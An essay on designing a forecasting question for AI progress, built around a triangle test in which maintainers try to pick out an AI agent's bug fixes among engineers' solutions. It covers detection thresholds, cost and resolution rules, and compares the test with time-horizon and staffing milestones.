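With a triangle test, these questions would not require an AI to pretend to be human. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, considers the focus on deception the main problem with common versions of the Turing test. A commenter on another AGI market at Manifold similarly objects that requiring a pass would exclude any AI that honestly admits to being one. The market's creator suggests having the human participants pretend to be AI too, editing their replies and adding delays. That might work, but it takes many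 extra measures to stop judges from relying on irrelevant cues, and none of them are needed when the agent's task is to fix a bug.

The question can then cover a week's work instead of a two-hour interview. The chance rate also stays the same no matter how many people take part, while the difficulty of the Metaculus test depends on the number of confederates.

The question's author still has to write rules that deal with three problems the triangle format doesn't solve: someone has to run the test, a tell could decide the result, and the engineers may be a poor standard of comparison.

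### A null result is the wrong criterion

It would be a bad rule to say the agent passes if evaluators don't score significantly above one third, because the easiest way to satisfy that rule is to run a small, careless test.

Suppose maintainers who read carefully would detect the agent's work in 20 percent of triads. The table gives the probability that the agent passes anyway, assuming the judgments are independent.

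| Judgments | Maintainers read every triad carefully | They read half and guess on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 86% | 94% |
| 30 | 57% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 41% |

A company could make its agent more likely to pass by hiring only a dozen busy judges and paying them per triad, which encourages them to rush. It could also run several small tests and publish only the best result. With 30 careful judgments per test, two attempts would give it an 82 percent chance of at least one pass.

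An upper bound on $P_d$ puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a pass. If the test has to rule out a $P_d$ of 15 percent or more with 12 judgments, the agent passes only if maintainers get at most one right, while guessing would get four right on average. Even a perfectly humanlike agent would pass only about 5 percent of the time, so its developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. The bound doesn't prevent careless judging, so the rules also need control triads.

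### A draft with numbers

The draft question below closes at the end of 2029. It uses the 40-issue protocol in two software projects, with longer tasks.

| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Domain and task length | 80 issues without a public fix, 40 from each of two large open-source projects. Engineers need a median of six to ten hours per issue. |
| Agent | One fixed model, publicly available for at least three months, with two separate runs per issue and no instruction to imitate people. A run may cost no more than an engineer's pay for the same issue. |
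| Human reference | Two professional engineers per issue, each with at least five years' experience, working without AI. |
| Evaluators | Twelve experienced maintainers from each project who have never judged the agent's work in a triangle test. |
| Triads | 480 judgments of two-human triads and 480 of two-AI triads, with all six orders equally common. |
| Attention check | Maintainers get at least 90 percent of the obvious control triads right. Otherwise the test doesn't count. |
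| Limit on detection | The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on $P_d$ is below 15 percent for each kind of triad, after allowing for repeated judgments. |
| Minimum acceptance | Other maintainers would accept at least 60 percent of the agent's solutions, and the agent's rate is at most 10 points below the engineers'. A solution that fails the hidden tests counts as rejected. |
| Attempts | The organisers register each test in advance and publish every result. Each model gets one attempt, and a pass counts only if a repeat with new issues and maintainers also succeeds. |
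| Yes or no | Yes if an agent meets every rule by the end of 2029. No if a registered test that meets the conditions takes place in 2029 and no agent has passed by then. |
| Nobody runs the test | The organisers cancel the question instead of resolving it as "no". |

The 15 percent limit is close to the difference that the Metaculus adversarial question allows, but it's still quite generous. A $P_d$ of 15 percent corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.1, at which people who knew what to look for could score 78 percent in a paired test. A 10 percent limit would be more convincing but would need more than twice as many judgments.

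With the correlations assumed for the 40-issue protocol, 480 judgments provide about as much information as 255 independent ones. The agent stays under the limit if maintainers are right at most 183 times out of 480, compared with the 160 expected from guessing. An agent whose work is indistinguishable would stay under the limit for both kinds of triad at least 90 percent of the time. Requiring a repeat lowers that to about 81 percent, which seems acceptable. Without a repeat, an agent exactly at the limit could have up to a 5 percent chance of passing, so if ten developers each tried such an agent, there could be a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass.

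Both kinds of triad must meet the limit, because an agent that always produces an average solution could pass if only two-human triads counted. But this requirement could delay a pass for years because models tend to repeat themselves, even if each solution is good. A question only about whether single patches can pass as human could drop the limit on two-AI triads and just report that score.

The acceptance rule uses the observed rates instead of a confidence bound to keep the test affordable. With 160 solutions from each side, an equally good agent would very rarely fall more than 10 points behind by chance, and an agent that is truly 20 points worse would get within 10 points about 3 percent of the time.

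Running this test would cost roughly $320,000 at $150 an hour, before paying for the model or the organisers. The engineers would work about 1,280 hours, at eight hours per solution. If a triad takes 40 minutes to judge, the maintainers would need nearly 770 hours for the main triads and the controls, and the acceptance reviews would add about 100. By comparison, one trial of the Kurzweil–Kapor test involves only 24 hours of interviews.

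Because of the cost, the rule for resolving the question if nobody runs the test could easily matter more than the detection limit. Suppose forecasters see an 80 percent chance that some agent could pass by 2029, but only a 30 percent chance that anyone will pay for a test. If the question resolved as "no" without a test, the right forecast would be 24 percent, and readers would mistake it for scepticism about AI. If the question were cancelled instead, forecasters could predict whether an agent would pass if someone did run the test. A separate question could cover whether anyone will run the test.

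If nobody tests a state-of-the-art AI in 2029 and none has passed earlier, Manifold's parity market instead resolves to its creator's own estimate of the probability that an existing system could pass. The creator promises not to trade, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but traders still have to predict one person's opinion. It would be better to set aside money for a final test when the question opens and to name the organisation that will run it.

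### Recognizable long after it matters

The most serious objection to such a question concerns timing. *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (Sempere, 2023), whose title refers to the fictional test for identifying androids in the film *Blade Runner*, argues that there may always be some way to identify an AI, and that this will have little to do with the AI's economic impact. For example, image models might keep a bias toward prettiness or struggle with hands and teeth, and language models might have catchphrases or not know the latest news. Sempere used the image model DALL-E 2 to change the jacket in a photo of himself, and liked the result enough to use it on his profiles. Signs that an AI had altered the photo didn't make it less useful to him.

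Sempere was writing about the definition of AGI in a forecast made the same week by Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on shorter-term questions. Under that definition, AGI arrives when a system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5 percent for knowledge who can also consult experts. The eight forecasters gave an average probability of 31 percent by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050. Their individual median years ranged from 2034 to 2060.

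Like Sempere, Samotsvety pointed out that people might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. The group kept the definition but told forecasters to interpret it "in spirit". That's reasonable for a quick survey of opinion, but it makes the forecasts hard to score. If AI does half of all office work in 2041 and judges can still identify it every time, forecasters who predicted AGI for 2041 and for 2060 could both claim to be right.

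A triangle test makes the problem worse in one respect, because judges can pick out work that is too good. Suppose maintainers notice only quality, and the agent starts out clearly worse than the engineers and improves steadily. Under the draft's limits, the agent has a better than even chance of staying under the detection limit on either kind of triad only while its average quality is within about 0.74 units of perceptual noise of the engineers' average, above or below. If it improves by two units a year, it spends about nine months in that range, and a test held every January could easily miss that period. The agent would then fail one year for being worse than the engineers and the next for being better, and the question would resolve as "no".

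The creator of the AGI market at Manifold handles this by rejecting any result in which judges spot the AI because it's too smart, too fast or has some other tell unrelated to ability. In a triangle test, that would mean deciding after each answer whether the maintainer had a legitimate reason for choosing it, and people don't always know their reasons. I would instead add a companion question about when independent maintainers will prefer the agent's solutions to the engineers' in, say, 60 percent of blind pairs. If that question resolves first, the agent will have surpassed the engineers before its work became indistinguishable from theirs.

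### An early pass, and a trend instead of a date

An AI can also pass too early because the test is too easy. Manifold's traders disagreed about what GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats showed. One saw strong evidence that AI could, or soon would, pass the full test. Another, who had taken part online, wasn't impressed by the participants and didn't think the test was high quality. A triangle test with tiny patches would lead to the same disagreement, since an agent and two engineers who each correct one line will often write identical patches. The market's creator has a similar worry about an AI that seems human for two hours but can't stay coherent for longer.

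An agent could also pass the test on long tasks and have little economic effect, because regulation prevents its use or because it costs more than the engineers. The cost limit in the draft addresses only the second possibility.

One way to make the question less dependent on a single length is to run the test every year with tasks that take engineers 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and sixteen hours, and to report d-prime for each. Here is an invented example:

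| Year | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | Length at which d-prime is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 hours |
| 2028 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8 hours |

In both years, d-prime rises by 0.2 each time the task length doubles. Forecasters could predict when the length in the last column will reach a working week, and they would get some feedback every year before that date.

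But longer tasks also give evaluators more to read, which makes the same small difference easier to see, as with portfolios of patches. Some of the rise from left to right would therefore occur even if the agent were equally humanlike at every length. Comparing the same column from year to year avoids this problem if the tasks and evaluators stay comparable.

Precision is a bigger obstacle. With 255 independent judgments, a d-prime of 1 has a margin of error of roughly 0.35. In the example, that's almost two doublings of task length, so if the estimate is two hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 35 minutes to nearly seven hours. Fitting one line through all four lengths would narrow the range somewhat, but would require paying for four large tests a year. Acceptance rates by task length would cost less, and should be reported with any such trend anyway, because d-prime doesn't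 show whether the agent is worse or better.

### Evaluators who learn

People may get better at recognising AI work as they use AI more, as the results for frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study suggest. The same agent could therefore pass the test this year and fail it next year.

Suppose maintainers pick the odd sample 36 percent of the time in 2027, and a new group scores 45 percent in 2028 with the same stored triads. The patches are the same, so if the two groups are otherwise comparable, maintainers have learned what to look for. Repeating some old triads every year would let the organisers separate changes in evaluators from changes in agents. They would have to keep the triads private, partly so that developers couldn't train an agent to avoid the features that revealed its work.

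If the forecast question is about the first pass, the 2027 result would count even if people did better later. Developers would then have a reason to arrange the test on the day of release, before anyone has had time to learn what is typical of the new model's work. The draft therefore requires the agent to have been public for three months before the test. A longer wait would be safer, but a newer model would often have replaced the agent by then.

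The organisers could also give evaluators labelled examples before the test. This would make scores from different years more comparable, since all evaluators would start with recent experience of the agent, but it would help them spot the agent's habits that are unrelated to quality. I'd keep untrained maintainers for the main result and use a trained panel as a second measurement, because a pass with the trained panel would be much more likely to last.

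Human work can change too, which is why the draft insists on unaided engineers, though that rule may become difficult to satisfy before 2029.

### Task length, research metrics and staffing

Forecasters who care about the effects of AI have mostly chosen other milestones, and none of these requires an AI to resemble a person.

Task length is the nearest alternative. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. It provides a number for each new model and a trend to extrapolate, and it doesn't penalize a model for having a recognizable style. But it is hard to decide which length matters. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, includes in its forecasting model the time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, needed to automate coding. One of its forecasters puts that horizon at one year of human work and another at 125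 years. In one version of the forecasting model, changing only this number moves the expected date from October 2028 to December 2029. Part of the disagreement is about how to count time when many people work on a task in parallel, and a triangle test with long tasks would face the same problem.

Chan and colleagues argue for tracking the automation of AI research inside companies, because benchmarks cover mainly software engineering and don't show whether AI speeds up real work. Their measures include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company distributes its computing power, and capital's share of research spending. These are much closer to what many forecasters want to know than whether a patch looks human. But companies hold most of the data and may share some of it only with auditors or governments, so a public forecasting question might never get an official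 answer. Chan and colleagues suggest outsiders could start by estimating headcount and computing power from public sources.

A staffing decision is the most direct milestone. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2026, one forecaster's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. This milestone is appealing because a company's preference reflects quality, speed and reliability together, and doesn't depend on whether anyone can recognise the AI's code.

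A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that no company faces this choice. If two forecasters disagreed about whether the milestone had passed, they couldn't settle it by imagining the outcome, because either choice might ruin the company. There is also a long stretch between layoffs being catastrophic and engineers no longer being worth their salaries, and it isn't clear from the definition where in that stretch the milestone falls. The forecaster who replied accepted these weaknesses but said the alternatives the project had considered all seemed worse.

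Another reader proposed comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. This gives a concrete figure, which labour law distorts less than it distorts layoffs. However, an AI that replaced every engineer very cheaply would barely show up in it. The creator of Manifold's AGI market prefers the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" and has suggested asking whether bosses filling remote jobs generally prefer AI to people. That includes cost, but somebody would have to survey the bosses and decide what "generally" means.

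A triangle test is easier to specify than any of the staffing milestones, but it measures economic impact less directly. It would be most useful alongside them, because cases where the results disagree are informative. If a company's spending on AI passes its engineers' payroll while maintainers still pick out the agent's work in most triads, Sempere's objection was right and forecasters should stop treating indistinguishability as a sign of economic impact. If agents pass on day-long tasks but companies keep hiring engineers at the usual rate, the reason is probably that a single issue leaves out parts of the job, such as deciding what to build.
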